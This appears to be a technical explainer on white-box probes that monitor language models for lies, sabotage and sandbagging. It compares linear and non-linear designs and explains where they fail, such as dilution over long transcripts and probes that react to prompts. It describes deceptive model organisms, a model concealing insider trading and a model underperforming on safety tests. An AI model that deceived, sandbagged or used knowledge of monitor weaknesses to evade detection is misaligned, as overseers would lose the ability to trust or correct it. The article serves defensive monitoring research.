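# Non-linear white-box monitors for detecting misaligned behaviour in language models

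## White-box monitors and how they are judged

A white-box monitor reads a language model's internal numbers while the model works and scores how likely the model is to be lying, sabotaging a task or otherwise misbehaving. A black-box monitor, usually another language model, reads only text. Researchers took up white-box monitors because they worried that a model could write innocent-looking text while deceiving its users or developers. Most published white-box monitors for lies and deception just compute a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Some researchers now try non-linear calculations, hoping to catch what a weighted sum misses.

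### What a linear probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. LLaMA2-7b, an older open model from Meta, has 32 layers and represents each token at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so the residual stream at a middle layer holds what the model has computed about the token and its context by that layer. Probes mostly read activations from the residual stream at middle layers.

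A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while the model itself stays fixed. They collect transcripts, label each one (deceptive or honest, say), run them through the model and save the activations. A linear probe then gives each activation h the score

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for every number in the activation and b is a constant. With a toy activation of two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), weights w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.

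Training finds the w and b that fit the labels. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that is treated as the probability of deception; a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The cross-entropy loss is −log σ(s) if the example was deceptive and −log(1 − σ(s)) if it was honest. For a score of 2, the loss is 0.13 in the first case and 2.13 in the second, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the average loss over all examples stops falling. The appendix to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception probes, gives the same loss in the compact form log(1 + e^(−ys)), with y = +1 for falsehoods and −1 for honest transcripts.

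The probe is a linear classifier even though the sigmoid is a curve. Because σ always increases, σ(s) exceeds 0.5 exactly when s exceeds 0, and it exceeds 0.9 when s is above roughly 2.2. For any such cut-off, the boundary between flagged and unflagged activations is the set of points where w·h + b equals a constant, which is a straight line in two dimensions and its flat equivalent in 4,096. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) therefore treats this kind of probe as a test of "raw linear separability", meaning whether one flat boundary can divide deceptive activations from honest ones. A non-linear monitor can use a curved boundary, or combine tokens and layers in ways that no fixed set of weights reproduces.

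Using a probe as a monitor also requires choosing a pooling rule and a threshold. The pooling rule, often a plain average, combines the probe's scores for each token in a reply into a single score. The monitor flags the reply if that score is above the threshold. For example, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a labelling protocol in which replies flagged by a linear probe go to a more expensive and more trusted labeller.

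### Scoring a monitor

The most common summary of a monitor's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random bad example scores above a random good one. Suppose a monitor gives three deceptive replies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest replies 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that good examples score above bad ones more often than the reverse.

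Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, requires a threshold. It is the average of the share of bad examples flagged and the share of good examples passed. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor above flags two of three deceptive replies and passes three of four honest ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 71%. Averaging the two shares prevents a monitor from scoring well by passing everything when most examples are good. If 990 of 1,000 replies are honest, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

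For a deployed monitor, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is usually the more informative measure. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 honest replies and 100 deceptive ones, with the threshold set so that exactly ten honest replies score above it. If 60 deceptive replies also score above it, recall is 60% at a 1% false-positive rate.

A monitor can have a high AUROC but poor recall at low false-positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents that use software tools, on activations from the open model GLM-4.7-Flash as it re-read transcripts from a Gemini model. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the transcripts containing falsification at a 2% false-positive rate, and 18.9% at 1%. If a service handled a million replies a day and a hundred were deceptive, a monitor with the 1% results would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day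 and catch about 19 of the deceptive replies.

### Misuse, misalignment and the supply of test cases

People want monitors to detect both misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a user asks for something harmful, such as help with a weapon, and the monitor has to recognise the request or the model's compliance. In misalignment, the model itself lies, sabotages its work, sandbags (deliberately underperforms on a test) or pursues a goal that it hides from its developers. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the scenario the team fears, in which a model becomes deceptively misaligned, deceives its evaluators into missing this, and after release takes harmful actions such as poisoning the training data of its successors.

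A probe that detects harmful requests well may not detect lies well. A request for nerve gas contains words about nerve gas, so a probe can do well by detecting the topic. A model that falsely denies having a hidden goal may write the same sentence as a model without one, so any difference has to be in the activations. Lies are also harder to label, because a person can identify a harmful request by reading it but has to know what the model believes to identify a lie. Transfer also fails in the other direction, because a model can give a user accurate instructions for causing serious harm without lying.

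The obvious alternative for both jobs is a black-box monitor. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual forms as trained text classifiers and other language models, which may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such a monitor has broad knowledge of the world, which a new probe lacks. According to FAR.AI, however, the monitor may itself be untrustworthy, or the text may contain nothing for it to detect. FAR.AI built a model to demonstrate each problem. The first judged the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it always declared its own transcripts about bioweapons safe. The second used the word "incidentally" in every reply about physics and denied doing so unless the questioner supplied a password.

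Both are model organisms, models that researchers train to show a known hidden behaviour so that they can test detectors on it. Researchers use them because they lack confirmed examples of what worries them most, capable models that acquired hidden goals and lie to protect them. However, a model trained to say something false may not be lying when it says it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is therefore lying only if it still believes otherwise. If it has come to believe the claim, or produces the words by reflex, a lie detector is correct not to flag the statement.

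Any monitor trained on artificial cases also faces distribution shift, meaning that its training data differs from the data it is used on. A careful test deliberately reproduces some of that difference. For example, researchers at Anthropic elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings, used half of the lie types to train the same models to classify their own lies, and tested them on the other half.

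### From a small neural network to linear probes

One early truth detector was non-linear. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and recorded a model's activations as it processed each one. They fed these activations to a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and tested it on each topic after training it on the other five. With activations from the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing would give 50%.

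Accuracy was lower on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. With the ordinary threshold of 0.5, it ranged from 56% to 64% depending on the layer. It rose to between 65% and 71% when Azaria and Mitchell used some of those sentences to choose a new threshold. Their study concerned false statements more than deception, since a model can write a false sentence by mistake. It also doesn't show whether the non-linearity improved accuracy, because they did not compare against a linear probe on the same activations.

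Later researchers mostly replaced the neural network with linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the Azaria and Mitchell classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, as *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) recounts. The same gap in training data could just as easily cause a linear probe to fail. Meanwhile, Burns and colleagues, among others, found that linear classifiers could separate true statements from false ones. Linear probes take little compute and require no change to the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes, all of them linear.

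### The linear reference point

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result for linear probes on deception. It tests whether a probe trained only on very simple examples can detect deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic settings. Cooney and colleagues call this detector the Apollo probe.

The main training set used true facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. Each fact appeared twice, word for word, as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discarded the last five tokens of each reply and fitted a logistic regression, the linear probe described above, to the activations on the rest. Natarajan and colleagues explain that this matters because, after "The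 blue whale is the", the model has not yet committed to "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot use the truth of the sentence and has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model. A second training set consisted of short role-play scenarios in which a character had a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive.

Llama wrote its own replies in the tests. In one scenario it acted as a stock trader and concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Other scenarios included role-play. These are misalignment-type behaviours rather than misuse, although the prompts supplied the circumstances and incentives. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat requests, and reported that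 the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. GPT-4o, given the transcripts as a black-box monitor, did about as well, although the researchers spent less effort tuning it. A probe trained on the role-play set also worked well with a follow-up question, in which the researchers append a question about honesty to the transcript and the probe reads the activations on the answer.

They judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence. The probe fired far less on the Alpaca replies, which had nothing to do with deception, and they took this as a sign that it might partly detect text *about* deception. If so, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat could flag well over 1% of honest replies in situations where the model might plausibly deceive.

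The 2026 correction concerns the same threshold. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match the published recall, which they cite as at least 96%, only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each Alpaca reply and picks the threshold that 1% of replies exceed. The code pooled the tokens of all the replies and took the 99th percentile of that pool, which gives long replies much more weight than short ones. For example, suppose 98 honest replies have 500 tokens each and low scores, while two have 10 tokens each and high scores. The two short replies supply only 20 of the 49,020 tokens, far too few to affect the 99th percentile, so both end up above the threshold and the true false-positive rate is 2% rather than the intended 1%.

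Correcting the calibration lowered recall on the role-play test set from 96% to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for that set. The correction does not change the AUROCs, because they do not depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that recall varied widely with small choices, such as which layer to use.

The probe has generalised less well in other tests. Natarajan and colleagues trained one in the same way on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On one of these, where models deny facts they know, it was 0.374. Linear probes trained on data from the matching dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a good linear boundary existed in almost every case, but training on the simple data had not found it. Von Klinski and colleagues returned to Llama 3.3 70B and had it play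 personas such as a flat-earther. They counted a falsehood as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a default assistant, a definition that can reasonably be disputed. The instruction-trained probe scored 0.862 when honest and false answers came with different system prompts, but 0.438 when both followed the same persona prompt, so it had apparently been responding to the prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that probes in this family detect that a model is operating under deceptive instructions, even when its answer is correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points to a harder case, in which a model has learned to deceive because its training rewarded deception, and there may be no such instruction to detect.

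### What would count as better

A higher AUROC than the Apollo probe's is not enough to show that a non-linear monitor is better, because a change of training data alone can produce one. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear probes in different configurations and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Von Klinski and colleagues raised an earlier linear lie probe's score on the shared-prompt persona test from 0.885 to 0.976, mainly by adding training questions whose correct answer disobeys an instruction. A fair comparison therefore gives both monitors the same transcripts and the same access to the model, and puts as much effort into tuning the linear monitor as the non-linear one.

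A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that a monitor works. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that a non-linear probe can memorise its training set and still fail on new inputs. This risk depends on the network and the data. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their labels at random, their network reached only 62.5% accuracy on the training examples, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not have just memorised them. A more demanding test measures recall on kinds of deception that were absent from training, at a low false-positive rate and with the threshold fixed beforehand.

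FAR.AI's team also wants white-box methods to do at least as well as black-box methods, which read only the text, in typical cases and to be more robust under adversarial pressure. A non-linear monitor that beats a linear probe but loses to a language model reading the same transcript would be attractive mainly because it takes less compute. If the aim is to catch misaligned models, the advantage has to appear on a model's own lies and sabotage, since a better detector of harmful requests may be no better at detecting a model that hides something.

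## How non-linear monitors compute a score

The activations for one transcript form a grid, with one activation for each token at each layer. The average of a linear probe's scores over tokens is still a weighted sum of activations. A non-linear monitor can apply a non-linear function to a single activation, combine tokens non-linearly, or apply a non-linear function to a block of the grid that covers many tokens and several layers. Researchers built some of these designs to detect harmful user requests (misuse) and others to detect a model's own falsehoods. The same formulas work for either purpose, since only the training labels change.

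### Within one activation

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and an example is bad if exactly one of them is high. The bad examples are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the good ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No linear probe can separate the bad examples from the good ones, because for any weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the scores of the two bad examples add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two good examples. The bad scores therefore cannot both be positive while the good scores are both negative.

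An MLP probe can separate them. Each of its hidden units computes its own weighted sum of the activation and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, an operation known as ReLU. The probe then takes a weighted sum of what the hidden units produce:

s = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

Each row of W holds the weights of one hidden unit, c holds the units' constants, and v holds the output weights. Two units, ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁), are enough for the toy example. With output weights of 1 and b = −0.5, both bad examples score 0.5 and both good ones score −0.5. Each unit switches on at its own flat boundary, and a network with many units can join pieces of these boundaries to approximate a curve.

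*Telling FIBS* uses a separate MLP probe with 256 hidden units for each of six layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for requests for help with cyberattacks, which is a misuse problem. Most of these monitors first pass each activation through two layers of 100 units.

Training an MLP can produce different solutions depending on its random starting weights. Training a linear probe is more predictable because logistic regression has no false minima, so an optimiser reaches much the same solution from any start. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starts and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data.

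Another way to make the boundary non-linear is to multiply activation values together. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts from a linear probe and adds terms for products of pairs of values, then triples, and so on up to a chosen degree. The paper calls the result a truncated polynomial classifier. In the toy example, a single squared term is enough, because (h₁ − h₂)² − 0.5 gives exactly the same four scores as the MLP.

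A full polynomial is far too large in practice. For an activation of 5,376 numbers, the size in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a linear probe has 5,377 parameters. A separate weight for every ordered pair of values adds 5,376², or about 28.9 million, and a weight for every triple adds about 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build each term from a limited number R of learned directions u:

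s = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (h·uₖᵣ)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to the highest degree and r from 1 to R. For each direction, the classifier computes a dot product with the activation, raises it to the power k and multiplies it by a learned coefficient λ, which can be negative. With R = 64, the quadratic term has 64 directions and 64 coefficients, or about 344,000 parameters. Each higher degree adds the same number, so a classifier of degree five has about 1.4 million in total. Using fewer parameters limits the quadratic term to interactions that its 64 directions capture.

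Oldfield and colleagues train the classifier one degree at a time. They first fit an ordinary linear probe and freeze it. They then train the quadratic term to reduce the cross-entropy loss of the combined score, freeze it, and move on to the cubic term. Each partial sum is therefore a working classifier, and stopping after the first degree gives exactly the original linear probe. When they trained all the terms together and computed the loss only on the full sum, the partial sums were unreliable.

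This allows the classifier to stop early on easy inputs. After adding each term, it converts the running score into a probability and stops if the probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. Suppose τ is 0.1. A prompt with a linear score of 3 has a probability of 0.95, so the classifier stops there. A prompt with a linear score of 0.4 has a probability of 0.60, so the classifier adds the quadratic term. If that term contributes 2.1, the score becomes 2.5 and the probability 0.92, so the classifier stops without computing the cubic term. With a smaller τ, the classifier computes higher-degree terms for more inputs.

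The polynomial form also allows an exact breakdown of a score. Any two activation values hᵢ and hⱼ contribute 2hᵢhⱼ Σᵣ λᵣuᵢᵣuⱼᵣ to the quadratic term, where uᵢᵣ is the i-th number in direction r. Oldfield and colleagues present this as an advantage over MLP probes, which offer no such breakdown. The practical benefit seems small so far, judging by their own example. For a prompt asking for instructions for a nuclear bomb, the score up to the quadratic term was 18.11, and the leading pairs contributed only 0.005 each. The evidence was spread over a very large number of small interactions, and the researchers acknowledge that the combinations have no obvious meaning to a human reader.

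The classifier is compared with two related models. One is an MLP with about the same number of parameters, which requires roughly 257 hidden units to match a degree-five classifier at this activation size. The other is a bilinear probe, which computes a sum of squared dot products, Σᵣ (aᵣ·h)². It resembles the quadratic term with every λ fixed at 1, so no direction can lower its score.

One of the designs in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The probe takes a weighted sum of a small selection of these features. This sum is non-linear in the activation because the autoencoder sets weak features to zero.

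With any of these designs, the score depends on whether the monitor averages over tokens before or after the non-linear step. The order makes no difference for a linear probe. Suppose a direction u gives h·u = 2 on one token and −2 on another. Averaging the activations first and then squaring h·u gives 0, whereas squaring first and then averaging gives 4. The MLP probe of Kramár and colleagues scores every token and then averages the scores. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over the whole prompt first, so their classifier cannot respond to a pattern that cancels out in the average, however many degrees it uses.

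### Across the tokens of a transcript

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of probes on forecasting models, gives the general form of a pooled score as g(φ(h₁, …, hₙ)), where φ condenses all the activations and g is a readout that turns the result into a score. The argument for pooling is that a single activation holds only compressed and filtered information about earlier tokens, so reading many positions recovers some of what any one position has lost.

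The simplest choice is the mean, s = (1/n) Σⱼ (w·hⱼ + b), which is still linear in all the activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring each token before averaging also lets researchers colour a transcript by token score and see where the probe responded.

Averaging dilutes a short run of high-scoring tokens. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token transcript score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.05, barely above that of a transcript where every token scores 0. The maximum, s = maxⱼ (w·hⱼ + b), is 5. If the transcript has 100,000 tokens and the same ten score 5, the mean falls to 0.0005 and the maximum is still 5.

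A monitor that takes the maximum of linear token scores is non-linear in the transcript but linear in each activation. Its score exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one activation lies on the wrong side of a flat boundary, which is the same for every token. Such a monitor can pick out one false sentence in a long reply, but it cannot recognise the pattern in the toy example, where a value is suspicious only if another value is low. Papers often call these monitors linear probes, so a paper that compares a "linear" probe with a "non-linear" one may be comparing two monitors that are both non-linear across tokens.

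A monitor can also take the maximum before applying the weights. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, every probe except the attention probe first condenses the activations into one vector, and one option is to take the largest value in each dimension across tokens. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the weights are (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so their maximum is 3. Taking the maximum in each dimension first gives (3, 3), which matches neither token and scores 0.

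A moving average is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Kramár and colleagues describe a version, from earlier work at Anthropic, that trains an ordinary mean-pooled linear probe and changes the pooling only when the monitor runs. It starts from m₀ = 0 and updates after each token by

mⱼ = α(w·hⱼ + b) + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁

with α = 0.5. The final score is the largest m that the transcript reaches. An isolated token scoring 5 among zeros brings m only to 2.5. A run of tokens scoring 5 brings it to 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, and after ten of them it is almost exactly 5. Sustained evidence thus counts for more than a single spike.

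An attention probe learns which tokens to weight instead of following a fixed rule. It has a query vector q, which measures how relevant each token is, and a value vector v, which measures how bad it is:

s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ)

The weights aⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Because they depend on the activations, the score is a non-linear function of the activations, even though q·h and v·h are both linear. The probe can use several heads, each with its own query and value vector, and add up their results. Kramár and colleagues put their small MLP before this step, so their attention probe is non-linear within each activation as well as across tokens.

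The research group EleutherAI adds a learned position bias, which raises or lowers a token's relevance according to its place in the transcript. A very large bias towards the end puts all the weight on the last token, so a last-token probe is a special case of this design. EleutherAI also sets every query to zero at the start of training, so the activations initially have no influence on the attention weights. The result still varies with the random initialisation. To reduce this variation, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains three attention probes from different initialisations and averages their scores.

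Attention reduces dilution but does not remove it. If the ten tokens that score 5 in the earlier example have a relevance q·h 5 units above that of all the others, they receive 60% of the total weight in a transcript of 1,000 tokens, and the score is 3.0. In a transcript of 100,000 tokens, they receive only 1.5% of the weight, because each of the many irrelevant tokens still gets a little, and the score falls to 0.07. To keep the score at 3.0, the relevance gap would have to grow from 5 to about 9.6. Training on short transcripts does not require a probe to learn so large a gap.

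Kramár and colleagues designed the MultiMax probe for this situation. It drops the weights and lets each head keep only its highest-scoring token:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Here h indexes the heads and yⱼ is the small MLP's output for the activation of token j. Different heads can pick different tokens, so one head might respond to a mention of a target and another to a request for working code hundreds of tokens away. The probe uses the hard maximum at inference, but not always in training. Kramár and colleagues also train some probes with ordinary attention and then run them with the maximum.

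Their other design, the maximum of rolling means, slides a ten-token window along the transcript, computes an attention-weighted average of the token values in each window, and takes the largest average as the score. It has ten heads by default. If the attention weights within a window are equal, a run of ten tokens that each score 5 gives an average of 5, while a single such token gives 0.5 if the other nine score 0. If the weights are very unequal, one token can largely determine its window's average, and the design behaves much like a plain maximum.

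Kramár and colleagues also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs. An early one was a MultiMax probe that combines its heads using learned weights instead of a plain sum. The final one multiplies each token's value by a positive gate, which also depends on the activation, and keeps the highest and lowest gated values for each head. The score is a weighted sum of these extremes, so both strongly suspicious and strongly reassuring tokens can affect it.

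### What a maximum costs on long transcripts

The maximum, however, is sensitive to noise. Suppose the token scores in a harmless transcript are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum is about 3.2 over 1,000 tokens and about 4.4 over 100,000, because a longer transcript has more chances to produce an extreme value.

With a fixed threshold, this drift causes false alarms. A threshold of 4 would flag about 3% of harmless transcripts with 1,000 tokens and about 96% of those with 100,000. Designers could raise the threshold for longer transcripts, but they would then miss weaker signals. A MultiMax probe adds up one maximum per head, so every head adds to the upward drift. Real token scores are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the actual drift may be smaller or larger.

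By contrast, the mean's noise shrinks as the transcript grows, with a standard deviation of about 0.032 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0032 at 100,000. But the signal from ten suspicious tokens shrinks faster, so it falls from 1.6 standard deviations in the shorter transcript to 0.16 in the longer one, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

Averaging over short stretches before taking the maximum helps with both problems. The mean of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the largest ten-token mean in 100,000 harmless tokens is on average no more than about 1.4. Ten consecutive tokens scoring around 5 still have a mean of about 5. The moving average with α = 0.5 falls in between, and its largest noise value is at most about 2.5. These designs assume that the evidence is in consecutive tokens. If the ten suspicious tokens are scattered through the transcript, an equally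 weighted ten-token window contains at most one or two of them, and a plain maximum does better.

### Across tokens and layers

A monitor can read several layers and still be linear. For example, a probe can join the activations from six layers into one long list and take a weighted sum of it. The linear baseline in *Telling FIBS* instead trains one probe for each of six layers, spaced between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, passes each probe's output through a sigmoid, and averages the results. The sigmoid makes this average technically non-linear, since it limits how much any one layer can contribute. But each probe still has one flat boundary, so it makes sense to treat the ensemble as the linear reference.

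*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applies probes to models' reasoning. It combines layers and tokens by passing activations from every second layer in the later part of the model through an MLP with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units, then taking the maximum over token positions. These probes have between 46 and 86 million parameters, far more than the other designs described here.

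Early-fusion covariance (EFC), one of the two span-wise probes in *Telling FIBS*, uses how features occur together. The idea comes from *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, a 2026 article by the interpretability company Goodfire about models of DNA. Some proteins bind to an RNA molecule only if a particular sequence sits exactly on a loop in the molecule. If a model has one feature for the sequence and another for the loop, averaging each one over positions shows that both are present somewhere, but not whether they are in the same place.

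Two transcripts can have the same mean activation but different covariances. Suppose one transcript has activations (1, 1) and (0, 0) on its two tokens, and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so no function of the mean can separate them. The average product of the two values is 0.5 in the first transcript and 0 in the second. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.25, gives a covariance of 0.25 in the first and −0.25 in the second. In a lie detector, the two values might stand for "the model is asserting something" and "this contradicts an earlier tool result", and the covariance would measure whether they tend to occur on the same tokens.

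EFC turns this into a score in several steps:

1. At each token it takes the activations from the six layers, rescales each to a standard size and joins them into one list. This is the "early fusion".
2. A learned matrix reduces the list to 64 numbers, and EFC averages these over the tokens to get a vector μ.
3. A separate learned matrix reduces the same list to another 64 numbers, gₜ for token t. EFC computes their covariance C = (1/n) Σₜ (gₜ − ḡ)(gₜ − ḡ)ᵀ, a table of 64 by 64 numbers, where ḡ is the mean of the gₜ.
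4. It blends C with a multiple of the identity matrix, in proportions of 90% to 10%, and takes the matrix square root, S. The blending keeps the result stable when there are few tokens, and the square root compresses very large variances.
5. It computes 256 features of the form aₖ·Sbₖ, where aₖ and bₖ are learned vectors.
6. It takes a weighted sum of these 256 features and the 64 numbers in μ, plus a constant.

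Without the centring and the square root, each of the 256 features would be the average over tokens of (aₖ·gₜ)(bₖ·gₜ). EFC is therefore close to a low-rank quadratic classifier that multiplies before averaging, the reverse of Oldfield and colleagues' order. EFC has no information about token order beyond what the activations contain, so shuffling them along the transcript does not change the score. *Telling FIBS* adapted EFC from an unpublished Goodfire library. The published Goodfire version uses two different projections instead of one in step 3 and does not subtract the mean. Its developers had found that subtracting the mean did not improve results on DNA.

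The axial probe, the other span-wise design in *Telling FIBS*, is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. A transformer's central operation, attention, updates each position with information from other positions. The probe first reduces every activation in its window to 256 numbers and adds a learned label for the layer it came from. It then applies four blocks, each with two attention steps. The first updates each position with information from the same and earlier tokens at its own layer, and the second with information from the other layers at its own token. A small MLP follows each step. The probe also has one extra row alongside the six layers, and it computes the score from this row at the last token. A final function keeps the score between −10 and 10.

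An attention probe applies the same query to every token, so a token's relevance score depends only on its own activation. In the axial probe, each position has its own query, so the probe can compare tokens with each other. It could in principle check a claim at the end of its window against something earlier in the window. The probe is called axial because it attends over two axes, tokens and layers, separately, which reduces computation. For 100 tokens and six layers, attending over all 600 positions at once would require 360,000 comparisons per block, whereas attending over tokens and then over layers requires 63,600.

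Of the four designs in *Telling FIBS*, the axial probe has the fewest built-in assumptions about how the model represents a falsehood. It can learn patterns that EFC cannot express, including ones that depend on order, but this flexibility also makes it more likely to memorise its training data.

### How follow-up questions work

Adding a follow-up question lets even a linear probe use the model's own non-linear computation. The monitor appends a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and writes the model's answer for it, such as "Yes." As the model processes that answer, its layers can combine the question with everything earlier in the transcript. The probe's score is linear in the activations on the answer, but those activations are a highly non-linear function of the transcript.

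The method does not require the model to confess, because it depends on the model's activations differing between true and false answers that someone else has written for it. *Telling FIBS* uses this difference by filling in "Yes." and "No." in separate runs and subtracting one probe score from the other to get the contrast score.

The subtraction removes whatever the topic adds to both scores. Suppose a probe scores a false answer at 1 and a true one at −1, but any conversation about fraud adds 3. After an honest reply about fraud, "Yes." is true and scores 2, while "No." is false and scores 4. After a lie about the weather, "Yes." is false and scores 1, while "No." is true and scores −1. The honest reply scores higher than the lie on "Yes." alone, so it wrongly appears more deceptive. Subtracting the "No." score from the "Yes." score gives −2 for the honest reply and 2 for the lie, which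 ranks them correctly.

For agents, *Telling FIBS* adds the question after every tool call, in a side branch of the transcript. The wordings include "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the more specific "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?". A misbehaving agent would have to answer "No." to conceal its behaviour, so the subtraction is reversed. Writing the more specific question requires the designers to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to expect, which they may not in real use.

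The span-wise probes in *Telling FIBS* read only the tokens of the final user and assistant turns, and the linear and MLP probes read only the last token of the answer. When a follow-up question is added, none of them reads the original transcript directly. All four rely on the model to have carried the relevant information forward, which leaves less for a complicated probe to do. A comparison between linear and non-linear probes may therefore give different results with and without a follow-up question.

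The self-report logit is a baseline that uses the same question but no probe. It is the log probability of the admitting answer minus that of the denying answer. If the model's probabilities after "Did you respond truthfully?" are 2% for "No." and 90% for "Yes.", the score is −3.8. If they are 0.01% and 99%, it is −9.2. The model would almost always deny lying in both cases, but the first transcript still ranks as more suspicious. This baseline requires no training data, so comparing a trained probe with it shows how much the probe adds to the information in the model's output probabilities.

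### Running costs

A probe's parameter count is a poor guide to how flexible it is. The table shows the four designs in *Telling FIBS* for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, such as Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba. The parameter counts are published, and the multiply-add counts are rough estimates from the formulas.

| Probe | What it reads at six layers | Parameters | Multiply-adds |
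|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token | 24,582 | About 25,000 in total |
| MLP ensemble | One token | 6,294,534 | About 6.3 million in total |
| EFC | Every token in the final exchange | 3,178,881 | About 3.1 million per token, plus roughly 1 million once |
| Axial | Every token in the final exchange | 7,347,969 | About 50 million per token |

The MLP ensemble has twice as many parameters as EFC, although it uses only a single token and cannot combine layers before scoring. For models with larger activations, it also has more parameters than the axial probe, because it needs a full-sized weight matrix for each layer, while the axial probe uses one matrix for all six layers.

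All of these methods add little computation compared with what the model already does. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does roughly 17 billion multiply-adds. The axial probe adds about 0.3% to the computation for each token it reads. The follow-up question adds more, because the model itself has to process the added text. If a question and answer take 20 tokens and the contrast score needs two runs, questioning an agent at each of 100 steps adds 4,000 tokens for the model to process. This assumes the system has stored its earlier computation on the transcript. Otherwise, it has to process the whole transcript again for each question.

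Early stopping can reduce the polynomial classifier's computation, but the saving matters little unless the monitor runs separately from the model. With activations of 5,376 numbers, the linear term takes 5,376 multiply-adds and the quadratic term about 344,000 more. If 95% of prompts stopped after the linear term and the rest after the quadratic one, the classifier would average about 4 times the computation of a linear probe, compared with 65 times if every prompt used both terms. But even the full degree-five version takes only about 1.4 million multiply-adds per prompt, while Gemma 3 27B performs about 27 billion for every token of the prompt.

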